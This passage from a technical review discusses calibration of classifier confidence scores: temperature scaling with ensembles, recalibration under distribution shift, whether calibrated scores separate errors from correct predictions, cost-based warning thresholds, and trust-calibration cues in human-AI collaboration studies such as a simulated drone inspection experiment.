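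Some designs fall between these extremes. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) builds four members from one pretrained vision transformer and reports that their calibration held up well as images became more corrupted. A common starting point therefore does not always remove the benefit. But every method in its pretrained comparison came from the same pretrained network, so we cannot tell from this test how much fully independent members would have added. Other low-compute designs do worse. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding that the members of BatchEnsemble, which share nearly all their weights, produce almost identical predictions.

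The 2019 ranking thus still holds for ensembles of separately trained or fine-tuned networks, but not for every system that averages several outputs. These ensembles need several times the computing resources of a single network. Before building one, engineers can check how often its members disagree on degraded images, because averaging cannot lower the confidence much if they almost never disagree.

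### Temperature before or after averaging

Engineers can combine ensembling with post-hoc recalibration, but the order matters. If they calibrate each network before averaging the predictions, the ensemble is generally underconfident.

Averaging the predictions of calibrated networks can produce an underconfident ensemble. In a constructed example with two equally common classes, one network uses the colour of a lesion and the other its outline. Each clue indicates the right class 80% of the time, independently of the other, and each network gives the class its clue indicates a probability of 0.8, so both networks are calibrated. They agree on 68% of lesions, and the average is then 0.8. But two independent clues that agree are right 94% of the time (0.64/0.68), so the ensemble is underconfident by 14 points on these lesions, because averaging doesn't count the second clue as additional evidence.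 When the networks disagree, the average is 0.5, which is correct.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove a general version for two classes. Let p be the predicted probability of the first class, and let y be 1 if that class occurs and 0 otherwise. They measure overconfidence by

D = average of [(y − p)² − p(1 − p)],

which is zero for a calibrated classifier, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. If an ensemble weights its members equally,

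D of the ensemble = average D of the members − 2 × (average variance of p among the members).

If every member of an ensemble is calibrated, the ensemble is underconfident whenever any two members' predictions differ, even though this disagreement is what makes an ensemble useful. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) reaches the same conclusion and recommends calibrating the final prediction instead of the members.

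Rahaman and Thiery measured the effect with ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Average of the unscaled networks, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

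Scaling the networks before combining them produced the best-calibrated members but the worst-calibrated ensemble. The members' average confidence must have been close to their accuracy of 71%. If the ensemble was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 65%, while its accuracy was 78%. In that case, slightly more than half of the roughly 13-point gap came from the rise in accuracy, and the rest from the fall in confidence.

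Fitting one temperature after averaging removed most of the ensemble's miscalibration. In all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, this temperature was below 1, so it raised confidence. Applying one shared temperature to every member before averaging, chosen to minimize the loss of the averaged prediction, worked about as well. The members are then slightly overconfident and the ensemble is nearly calibrated. Rahaman and Thiery suspect that a similar loss of confidence explains cold posteriors, since Bayesian averaging also combines many networks and sharpening the posterior would offset that loss.

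Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared two approaches on image, text, tabular and graph data: giving each ensemble member its own temperature and using one shared temperature. On CIFAR-10, separate temperatures improved the members' calibration but worsened the ensemble's. A shared temperature improved the ensemble on three of the four tasks, though often only modestly, and could harm it on the graph task.

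Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared two rules for when to stop training the networks in an ensemble. The first stops each network when its own held-out loss stops improving, and the second stops them all when the ensemble's held-out loss stops improving. Under the second rule, the networks trained for longer and were generally worse calibrated individually, but the ensemble had a lower error rate and log loss on every task. Temperature scaling then brought no significant further benefit.

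The preferred order of temperature scaling and averaging can reverse under distribution shift. Roschewitz and colleagues found that fitting temperatures after averaging gave better calibration on unshifted data for five of their eight datasets, while fitting them before averaging was consistently better on shifted data. Scaling the members first probably helps under shift because it leaves the ensemble underconfident, giving it the same margin against shift as the underconfident networks tested by Hekler and colleagues. Scaling after averaging may still be better if the shift is mild.

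Rahaman and Thiery tested averaging before scaling on one kind of shifted data, CIFAR-10 images with added noise. Averaging before scaling reduced ECE to 1.7%, from 15.1% for the plain ensemble. This does not contradict the later result, because they did not test scaling before averaging on these images, and they had trained the networks on 1,000 images with mixup, which blends pairs of images and tends to cause underconfidence. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey mentions two more studies that point to such interactions. Kumar and colleagues found in 2022 that calibrating ensemble members can help under shift, and Wen and colleagues found in 2021 that combining ensembles with data augmentation can harm calibration.

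Engineers who expect the images in use to resemble the held-out images should therefore average the members' predictions first and then fit the temperature. Those who expect a substantial shift have some reason to scale each member before averaging, if they can accept needless warnings on ordinary cases.

### Recalibrating with few or no new labels

If only the class frequencies change, as in the earlier Platt scaling example, engineers who know the new frequencies can use them to correct the model's probabilities without new labels, provided that the examples within each class still look the same.

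If the engineers expect the images themselves to change, they can simulate the change by randomly distorting the held-out images before fitting the recalibration, as Tomani and colleagues proposed in 2021. The labels stay valid because blurring an image of a melanoma doesn't change the diagnosis. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that the benefit depends on how closely the distortions match the real shift. For example, a temperature fitted on blurred images may be wrong for images taken with a new type of skin lamp.

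In 2022, Yu and colleagues proposed another method, which learns to predict the right temperature from the setting where the data were collected. It needs labelled data from several settings, such as different hospitals, and assumes that the new setting resembles them. Roschewitz and colleagues consider this highly impractical.

Density-aware calibration needs only the original held-out data. It measures how far an image lies from its nearest neighbours in the network's internal features and adjusts the temperature accordingly. It assumes that this distance correlates with overconfidence. In tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, it substantially improved calibration on mammograms, worsened it on tissue slides when combined with some recalibration methods, and had little effect on many other datasets.

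Adding images unrelated to the task when fitting the recalibration worked better. The added images were photographs of textures, about one for every ten held-out images. Adding them improved the calibration of single networks under shift on all eight tasks, even the medical ones. Ordinary temperature scaling with the added textures did at least as well as a more complex method designed for such data, so the extra images mattered more than the method.

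Pictures of textures are unlikely to contain any information about a new mammography scanner. They probably push the fit towards lower confidence, which helps under most shifts because most shifts cause overconfidence. But using them sometimes made calibration on familiar data substantially worse. The remedy also often failed for ensembles, where it worsened calibration under shift on the retinal images, mammograms and tissue slides, perhaps because averaging had already lowered the confidence.

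Changes to training can have a similar effect. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing with a penalty on very concentrated probabilities. Without recalibration, this halved ECE under shift on two of the datasets compared with ordinary training. It again often worsened calibration on familiar data, and it had no consistent advantage after recalibration.

The engineers need some new labels to find out how accurate the classifier is in the new setting, because none of these remedies can establish that. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so even a small sample is very useful. With 100 labelled images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 4 percentage points. Such a sample would probably reveal the 14-point error of the blurred-camera example, but not an error of 3 points. This works only if the labelled images are a random sample of the new ones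 and the data don't change again, whether because of another new camera or because of the warnings themselves.

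## Does a calibrated score tell right answers from wrong ones?

Even perfect recalibration can leave scores that are useless for deciding when to warn that a prediction may be wrong. The constant score from the first section is the extreme case, since it is calibrated but identical for right and wrong predictions. A warning system needs scores that are lower for wrong predictions than for right ones. Ranking quality measures how well the scores meet this need, and it depends only on their order.

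### What a perfectly calibrated alarm catches

In this constructed example, a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 10,000 predictions, each with one of three scores, and a clinic warns the physician whenever the score is below 0.90.

| Score | Predictions | Correct | Errors | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 9,000 | 8,820 | 180 | No |
| 0.80 | 800 | 640 | 160 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 200 | 100 | 100 | Yes |

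The alarm flags 1,000 predictions, of which 260 are errors. The other 740 warnings are needless, and 180 of the 440 errors (41%) reach the physician without a warning, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated. The alarm misses so many errors because confident predictions are so common. A 2% error rate on 9,000 predictions produces 180 errors, while a 20% error rate on 800 produces 160.

If the scores are calibrated, errors make up at most 10% of the predictions without a warning and more than 10% of those with one. Engineers can forecast the number of errors on each side of the threshold without new labels by adding up 1 − score over the predictions. For the 9,000 confident predictions, the forecast is 9,000 × 0.02 = 180 errors.

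But calibration also limits how precise the alarm can be. In a two-class problem, the largest softmax value is never below 0.5, so a calibrated classifier is right at least half the time at every score. At least half of its warnings are therefore for correct predictions, whatever the threshold. With K classes, at most 1 − 1/K of the warnings can point to an error.

Within these limits, calibrated classifiers with the same accuracy can differ enormously. Each of the following makes 440 errors in 10,000 predictions and has an ECE of zero:

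| Classifier | Scores | Warnings | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.956 for all | 0 | 0 | 440 |
| Three-level | 0.98, 0.80 and 0.50, as above | 1,000 | 260 | 180 |
| Two-level | 0.996 for 9,000 and 0.596 for 1,000 | 1,000 | 404 | 36 |

The two-level classifier gives as many warnings as the three-level one but misses one-fifth as many errors. They differ in refinement error, which ECE does not measure.

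### Measuring ranking quality

The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of errors the alarm flags against the share of correct predictions it flags, for every possible threshold. For the three-level classifier, a threshold of 0.90 flags 59% of the errors and 7.7% of the correct predictions. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen error, with a tie counted as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for the constant classifier, 0.76 for the three-level one and 0.93 for the two-level one.

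A risk-coverage curve is closer to how people use scores to flag likely errors. It describes a system that keeps the predictions with the highest scores and hands the rest to somebody else. Coverage is the share of predictions the system keeps, and risk is the error rate among the kept predictions.

| Coverage | Constant | Three-level | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 0% |
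| 98% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The area under the risk-coverage curve is small for any accurate classifier, even one with useless scores. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) therefore uses the area between the classifier's curve and that of a perfect ranking. A perfect ranking places every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one, so its risk stays at zero up to a coverage of 95.6%. The excess area is 0.020 for the three-level classifier and 0.043 for the constant one.

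A perfect ranking is usually impossible because some outcomes cannot be predicted from the input, so a high excess area may reflect difficult questions more than a poor score. When Rabanser and Papernot tested Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, on MMLU questions, the excess area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. AUROC summarises all thresholds, but an alarm uses only one, so two classifiers with the same AUROC can perform quite differently at that threshold.

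### When temperature scaling changes the order

With two classes, the confidence after temperature scaling is 1/(1 + exp(−m/T)), where m is the margin between the two logits. A larger margin gives a higher confidence at every temperature, so temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores or the AUROC.

With more classes, the confidence is

1 / (1 + sum over the other classes of exp(−gap/T)),

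where each gap is the top logit minus the logit of another class. The order can now depend on T, as these two constructed predictions show:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.965 | 0.787 |
| 2.8, 0, −17.2 | 0.943 | 0.802 |

Doubling the temperature replaces each term in the sum by its square root. For the prediction with logits of 4, 0 and 0, the terms for the two rivals grow from 0.018 to 0.135 each, or 0.271 together. The other prediction has only one serious rival, whose term grows from 0.061 to 0.247. As the temperature rises, confidence therefore depends more on how many rivals a prediction has and less on how strong the strongest one is.

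Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because two scores are equal only at isolated temperatures, but that doesn't seem to be enough to show this. The two predictions above have equal scores only at a temperature of about 1.73, yet any higher fitted temperature puts them in the new order. Experiments are needed to show how often swaps happen and whether they help. Rabanser and Papernot cite Galil and colleagues (2023), who found that temperature scaling improved ranking slightly.

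Other recalibration methods can change the ranking of predictions more, for better or worse. Isotonic regression and histogram binning can merge different scores into one, and if an alarm can flag only some of the tied predictions, the selection among them has to be random. Methods that treat classes differently can separate predictions that had the same score. In the example from Gupta and Ramdas, recalibrating each diagnosis separately would replace the shared score of 0.6 with scores of 0.2 and 1, which would greatly improve the ranking. In practice, this extra flexibility may hurt the ranking more than it helps. According to Rabanser and Papernot, Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) found that vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration consistently lowered AUROC.

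### Tests on image classifiers

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) challenged the common assumption that better calibration makes errors easier to find. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with methods known to improve calibration, then measured how well the confidence scores separated right from wrong predictions. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for two of the networks.

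| Training method | 110-layer ResNet: ECE | AUROC | DenseNet: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.14% | 0.908 | 2.96% | 0.929 |
| Mixup (blended pairs of images) | 2.97% | 0.869 | 1.39% | 0.912 |
| Focal loss | 1.60% | 0.907 | 1.36% | 0.923 |

Mixup improved calibration but made errors harder to detect from the confidence score. Focal loss improved calibration more and did little harm to error detection. Label smoothing was the worst at ranking correct predictions above errors, with an AUROC of 0.819 for the ResNet and 0.845 for the DenseNet. AUROC fell less on CIFAR-100, where label smoothing lowered the ResNet's from 0.850 to 0.829.

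Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to these methods lowering confidence for all images, including easy ones that the network classifies correctly, so the scores of right and wrong answers overlap more. Label smoothing fits this explanation well because it sets the same target margin for every image, which probably erases some information about which images were hard.

These results concern changes to training. For temperature scaling, Zhu and colleagues found that ranking got slightly worse when they fitted the temperature on held-out data. Even when they chose it on the test set, which gives the method an unfair advantage, the gain was negligible. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) likewise reports that temperature scaling hardly helps to find errors, and that popular calibration methods often make errors harder to find on ImageNet.

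*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disputes the general conclusion and argues that calibration can help detect errors in some tasks with suitable techniques. Zhu and colleagues themselves accept that better calibration need not mean worse ranking. They combined two training techniques that favour weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, this raised AUROC from 0.908 to 0.938 and cut ECE from 4.14% to 0.50%. The two goals are therefore compatible, but a lower ECE is not evidence of better ranking.

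Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee that confidence scores will better separate right answers from wrong ones. Late in the training of the same ResNet, test accuracy kept rising while AUROC fell. Engineers who stop training at the best accuracy may therefore get confidence scores that are slightly worse at flagging errors.

Rabanser and Papernot repeated the comparison in 2025 with three networks on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling lowered ECE for all three but left the excess area largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the excess area the most. The pattern was the same for Gemma 3 4B on multiple-choice questions, where the ensemble consisted of five fine-tuned copies of the model. Averaging the outputs of an ensemble can reorder predictions because it lowers the score where the networks disagree.

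To look for information that the confidence score leaves out, they also trained a small second network to predict, from the internal features of a ResNet-18, whether the ResNet's answer was wrong. On CIFAR-10, the second network added little to the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars, it predicted errors substantially better than the confidence score, with or without temperature scaling. It added much less to the scores of an ensemble. Engineers can run this test on their own classifier to find out whether they could detect its errors better without improving the classifier itself.

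In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) measured how much they had to alter an image before the classifier changed its answer, and compared this amount with that for other images of similar confidence. Images that needed unusually little alteration were wrong more often than their scores indicated, even after the researchers had applied temperature scaling to all the classifiers.

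### Routing, intensive care and news

Results from outside image classification support the same conclusion. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) studies a system that decides, for each input, whether a simple decision tree can replace a random forest of 1,500 trees. A small classifier, the gate, scores how likely the tree is to be nearly as accurate as the forest, and the system uses the tree when this score is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on held-out data so that, with 90% confidence, the tree is unacceptably worse on at most 20% of the inputs it receives. Coverage is the share of inputs that go to the tree.

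| Further recalibration of the gate | ECE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.184 | 44.6% |
| Beta calibration | 0.060 | 42.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.071 | 42.1% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.048 | 39.8% |

These figures are averages over 35 datasets at one level of tolerance. Recalibration cut ECE by about two thirds or more, but coverage fell slightly. A gate with perfect knowledge would have sent 74% of inputs to the tree. Uddin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the gate's weak ranking, which had a median AUROC of only 0.58.

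Their explanation for the slight fall in coverage, that recalibration lowered scores that had been too high, is incomplete. The procedure selects the largest group of top-scoring inputs that passes the safety test, so a map that keeps the order of the scores would leave coverage unchanged. On some datasets the fitted maps must have merged scores or reversed their order, or something else in the procedure must have changed. The 2.5-point fall is small enough that a single dataset could account for nearly all of it.

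Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that use hospital records and chest X-rays to predict 25 conditions in intensive care patients. Here AUROC instead measures how well a model separates patients who have a condition from those who don't. The researchers removed the least certain predictions step by step and recalculated the AUROC of the rest. The selective AUROC is the average over all these steps. If the models had been less certain when they were wrong, it should have been higher than the ordinary AUROC.

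| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFuse (records and X-rays) | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.08% |
| MedFuse with temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 1.97% |
| MedFuse, more weight on rare conditions in training | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.88% |

Removing uncertain cases made MedFuse worse on average, and temperature scaling made no difference. Giving more weight to patients with rare conditions during training improved the selective AUROC but more than doubled the ECE. The improvement varied widely between conditions and was rarely statistically significant, so it is weak evidence for this remedy. Still, the result again shows that calibration can worsen while the score becomes more useful for flagging errors.

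Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the problem to severe miscalibration that the overall ECE hides. MedFuse's calibration error averaged 49% among patients who had a condition, compared with 9% among those who did not. But even a perfectly calibrated model can score badly on this measure, because the measure groups patients by their true outcome. Suppose a condition affects 5% of patients and a model predicts "absent" with a confidence of 0.95 for everyone. The model is perfectly calibrated, yet its accuracy for patients who have the condition is zero and the gap is 95 points. MedFuse's large errors may therefore reflect weak ranking rather than wrong probabilities. This distinction doesn't help the patients, since an alarm set at 0.90 would still miss everyone in the example who has the condition.

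In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that judge whether a news article is positive, neutral or negative about a given person or organisation. As a simple error alarm, they flagged the least confident 10% of predictions. The last column is calculated from their error rates.

| Test set | Error rate, all predictions | Error rate, flagged 10% | Share of all errors flagged |
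|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian news | 13.2% | 42.2% | 32% |
| Slovenian news (AspectBench) | 7.6% | 33.6% | 44% |
| Slovenian news (SentiCoref) | 20.1% | 41.7% | 21% |
| English political news | 16.5% | 45.2% | 27% |

Errors were two to four times as common among the flagged predictions as overall, so the confidence scores contain useful information. But more than half of the flagged predictions were correct, and more than half of the errors were not flagged. Two other measures of uncertainty, one based on the whole probability vector and the other on disagreement among repeated predictions with dropout, ranked the errors about as well as the confidence scores did.

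### Setting the threshold by cost

Calibrated values are still useful for some decisions. If the physician has time to review a fixed number of cases, ranking alone is enough, because the system can flag the cases with the lowest scores. But if the clinic wants to issue a warning whenever it can be expected to do more good than harm, it needs to know how likely an error is.

Let L be the cost of a missed error and W the cost of a needless warning. Assume for now that a warning always leads the physician to correct an error. For a prediction with a calibrated score s, the average costs are

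without a warning: (1 − s) × L

with a warning: s × W.

The warning is worthwhile when s × W is less than (1 − s) × L, which means when

s < L / (L + W).

If a missed error is nine times as bad as a needless warning, the threshold is 0.90. A ratio of 3 gives 0.75, and a ratio of 99 gives 0.99. A clinic that picks 0.90 because it sounds cautious is in effect treating a missed error as nine times as bad as a needless warning, perhaps without meaning to.

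The formula works only if the scores are right. Suppose that, before recalibration, the three-level classifier's scores were 0.999, 0.95 and 0.70 instead of 0.98, 0.80 and 0.50. The order is the same, and so is the AUROC of 0.76. With L = 9 and W = 1, the costs are:

| Rule | Needless warnings | Missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | 440 | 3,960 |
| Warn below 0.90, scores too high | 100 | 340 | 3,160 |
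| Warn below 0.90, calibrated scores | 740 | 180 | 2,360 |
| Always warn | 9,560 | 0 | 9,560 |

Recalibration lowers the cost by a quarter without changing how the predictions are ranked. Better ranking would lower it further, since the two-level classifier's cost is 920 at the same threshold.

Engineers with labelled held-out data could get the same saving without recalibrating, by trying different thresholds on the original scores. They would find that 0.97, for example, works as well as 0.90 does on the calibrated scores. This is a good solution for a single alarm with fixed costs. Uddin and colleagues also chose their threshold from labelled data, which is why their safety guarantee did not depend on calibration. Calibrated scores are more useful when costs vary between patients or change over time, because the formula then gives the new threshold without another search.

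If the harm from an error depends on the true class, the top score is not enough to decide what to do. Suppose the skin classifier predicts "mole" with a confidence of 0.93 for two patients. It gives the first patient probabilities of 0.06 for melanoma and 0.01 for a wart, and the second 0.01 for melanoma and 0.06 for a wart. If a missed melanoma does 100 units of harm, a missed wart 1 and a needless warning 2, a warning does 1.86 units of harm on average for either patient. Giving no warning does 6.01 for the first patient and 1.06 for the second, so only the first should get a warning. This calculation requires full calibration, not just calibration of the top class.

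The formula's weakest assumption is that a warning always leads to a correction. If only a share r of the flagged errors gets corrected, the threshold becomes rL/(rL + W). Chatterjee and colleagues measured r for a second model instead of a person. On SentiCoref, the alarm flagged 216 predictions, of which 90 were wrong. Replacing them with the second model's answers corrected 24 of the 90 errors but made 59 of the 126 correct answers wrong. With r at 24/90 and a cost ratio of 9, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.71, and the three-level classifier should no longer warn about the 800 predictions scored at 0.80. The new errors raise W, which lowers the threshold further. For a human user, both r and W depend on how that person responds to the warnings.

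## How does a warning against over-trust use the confidence score?

The warnings described so far appear whenever the AI's confidence score is low. A warning against over-trust also depends on the user. It appears when the user relies on the AI for a task that the user would probably do better alone.

Either trigger can issue a warning when the other does not. In this constructed example, the skin classifier is calibrated, and physicians accept its diagnosis in all three cases.

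| Case | Classifier's score | Physician's own accuracy | Warning if score is below 0.90 | Warning against over-trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee, unclear image | 0.80 | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| Specialist, unclear image | 0.80 | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| Specialist, clear image | 0.93 | 0.97 | No | Yes |

The low-score warning could harm the trainee's patients, because a trainee who overrules the classifier on low-score images lowers the accuracy from 80% to 65%. The warning also does not appear on the clear image, where the specialist would do better than the classifier.

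Calibration matters more for the over-trust trigger than for the low-score trigger. Engineers can tune a single fixed threshold on uncalibrated scores, as with the cost-based threshold. The over-trust trigger's threshold is the user's own chance of success, which varies by person and task, so the score has to be a probability on the same scale.

### Inferring trust from choices

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, turned this idea into a working rule. "Trust calibration" means matching a person's trust to an AI's reliability, which is a different thing from calibrating scores. Their framework has three quantities:

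- P_auto, the chance that the AI succeeds at the task
- P_man, the chance that the user succeeds at it alone
- P_trust, the user's own estimate of P_auto

Nobody can observe P_trust directly, and questionnaires would interrupt the work. Okamura and Yamada therefore infer it from behaviour. If a user hands a task to the AI, they assume that the user expects the AI to do it better. The system then only has to check whether that expectation is wrong, so it detects over-trust when

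the user chooses the AI, and P_man > P_auto.

Under-trust is the reverse, when the user works alone although P_man < P_auto.

The system warns the user with a trust calibration cue if the current choice and at least one of the previous two were over-trusting. The cue appears right after the user chooses the AI. Okamura and Yamada argue that people need such a prompt because over-trust can sustain itself, since users would need new evidence to change their minds but get that evidence only by changing what they do.

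People may use an AI because it is faster or because they are busy, so choosing it does not necessarily show that they trust it. Okamura and Yamada accept this and suggest multiplying P_man by a factor that reflects the user's willingness to do the task. With a factor of 0.8, a user's success rate of 0.75 is treated as 0.60, so the system would no longer warn about an AI with a success rate of 0.68.

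### The drone experiment

Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people online to fly a simulated drone along a road and look for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose whether to rely on the drone's automatic inspection or check a photograph themselves. One group received no cues. Each of the other groups received a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a picture of the drone with cartoon eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

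The weather was good for the first six checkpoints, and the automatic inspection was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began, and the automatic inspection's success rate fell to 50%. The instructions gave the average success rate of manual inspection as 75%, and a gauge on the screen always showed the reliability of the automatic inspection. The analysis covers the 116 people who inspected at least 15 checkpoints. The other 78 steered the drone off the route and ran out of time.

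| Group | People | Manual choices, good weather | Manual choices, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Without a cue, people barely changed their behaviour, even though the gauge and the storm made the problem obvious. All four groups with cues chose manual inspection significantly more often in the storm than before it, but only the group with the written message chose it significantly more often than the group without cues.

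The evidence for better results is weaker, because the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. The written message did significantly raise d′, from 0.38 to 0.92. This measures how well people and drone together told damaged roads from undamaged ones. The accuracy figures are also close to what we would expect from the change in choices. Manual inspections in the storm were right 86% of the time, so a group that inspects by hand 63% of the time should reach about 73% accuracy, and one that does so 22% of the time should reach about 58%.

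Some of the apparent over-trust may have been haste. The researchers estimated that inspecting all 22 required checkpoints by hand would take 550 seconds, but the time limit was 510. Participants who used the automatic inspection in the storm may have known it was unreliable but wanted to finish.

The larger limitation is that the experimenters set the AI's reliability themselves. The system treated P_man as greater than P_auto for every participant throughout the storm, and no network estimated either value. The experiment therefore tested whether cues change behaviour when the system is told in advance whether the human or the machine would do better, not whether a confidence score could supply that information. The gap between human and machine was also very wide (86% against 50%), so even a poor estimate would have ranked them correctly.

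The same is true of a follow-up with 70 people in Okamura (2020), *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, which added cues for under-trust. The success rate of the automatic inspection was fixed at 88% in good weather and 50% in bad. Among people who started in good weather, those with cues chose manual inspection 19% of the time before the storm, 50% during it and 22% after. Those without cues chose it 23%, 28% and 26% of the time. In Okamura's design, a separate "trust calibration AI" has to estimate both success rates, and a confidence score would be used at that step.

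### What miscalibration does to the rule

Suppose that P_auto comes from a network's confidence score and that the user's success rate is 0.75. The user has repeatedly chosen the AI in both of these constructed cases:

| Network | Raw score | True accuracy | Result with the raw score | Result with the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.92 | 0.68 | No cue | Cue |
| Underconfident | 0.70 | 0.85 | Cue | No cue |

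The overconfident network fails to trigger a needed warning. If the user keeps relying on it, 32 tasks in 100 go wrong, compared with 25 if the user had worked alone. The underconfident network triggers a needless warning, and following it results in 25 errors per 100 instead of 15. In this example, following the needless warning adds more errors than missing the needed one.

Gaps of this size occur in real networks. The 110-layer ResNet of 2017 had an accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-100 and, if it was overconfident at every score, an average confidence of about 89%. For a user with a success rate of 75%, the network's average confidence is above the user's rate, but its accuracy is below it. The underconfident ConvNeXt had an average confidence of roughly 77% and an accuracy of roughly 86%, so a user with a success rate of 80% could expect many needless warnings.

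Temperature scaling can correct both constructed cases. With two classes, a temperature of about 3.2 lowers the 0.92 score to 0.68, and a temperature of about 0.49 raises the 0.70 score to 0.85. Waiting for a second over-trusting choice cannot replace this correction, because an overconfident network tends to err in the same direction every time.

Some calibration errors don't affect the warnings. If the score is 0.97 and the true accuracy is 0.80, the error is 17 points, but the system correctly shows no cue because both numbers are above the 0.75 threshold. If the score is 0.77 and the true accuracy is 0.73, an error of only 4 points suppresses a needed cue, though the harm is small. ECE is a poor guide to how many cues will be wrong, so engineers would do better to check calibration near their users' success rates.

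An error in P_man has the same effect as one in the score. If the system assumes that a user succeeds 75% of the time but the true figure is 65%, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.70 will trigger a needless cue.

People who see a miscalibrated score make similar mistakes without any trigger rule. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then made a final decision. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average score was 60%, 70% or 80%. With the calibrated scores, the AI's help raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. The gain was 7.2 points with the overconfident scores, because people adopted more wrong advice, and 6.5 points with the underconfident ones, because they rejected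 more good advice. Fewer than 30% of the people in either miscalibrated group noticed the problem.

Users may learn to correct for a bad score with enough practice. In the experiments of *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants became more accurate over repeated trials with overconfident and underconfident scores, and even with scores that were higher when the AI was more likely to be wrong. A fixed trigger rule cannot learn, so an experienced user might discount a score of 0.92 that the warning system still treats as accurate.

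### Where later systems get their estimates

Later systems replace the fixed reliability of the drone experiment with estimates from several sources. Pred-RC, which Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) describe in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, is the method closest to post-hoc recalibration. They tested it on a task in which people either read five distorted characters in an image or left the job to a ResNet-18. The network's confidence is the product of its top softmax values for the five characters, and a logistic regression converts this product into a probability of success, p.

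A second network predicts how likely the user is to choose the AI with and without a cue. Pred-RC shows the cue if it would bring this likelihood closer to p by more than a set margin. In one case p was 0.854, and the predicted chance of choosing the AI was 0.657 with the cue and 0.349 without it. The cue was predicted to reduce the gap from 0.505 to 0.197, so Pred-RC showed it, and the user correctly chose the AI.

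In a pilot experiment, raw confidence guided people better than the recalibrated score p, presumably because p was nearly always close to 0 or 1. The system therefore used raw confidence as the cue and p to decide when to give it.

In the main test, Fukuchi and Yamada compared 52 people who worked with Pred-RC with an earlier group of 151 who had received cues at random. People in the earlier group chose less well between the AI and themselves as the number of cues fell, but the number of cues made little difference with Pred-RC. This is encouraging evidence for selective cues, but it does not show that p was accurate. Fukuchi and Yamada fitted the regression on training datasets, so p may be too high if those datasets included images the network had learned from.

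Pred-RC also does not account for the user's ability, as its designers point out. If p is 0.70, it is designed to get the user to rely on the AI about 70% of the time. But participants were right on 84.4% of the images they read themselves. If they were equally accurate on images where p is 0.70, relying on the AI 70% of the time would give an accuracy of about 74%, 10 points lower than working alone.

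Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimate the user's ability for each case. Their participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from five facts such as age and occupation. Each participant first judged 20 cases without help. The system fitted a decision tree to these answers, turned it into simple rules and let the participant correct them. For each new case, it applied the rules to the ten most similar past cases with known outcomes and counted how often the rules were right. Less similar cases counted for less and pulled the estimate towards 50%. In a small study, people's stated confidence, which is easier to collect, had no significant relation to their accuracy.

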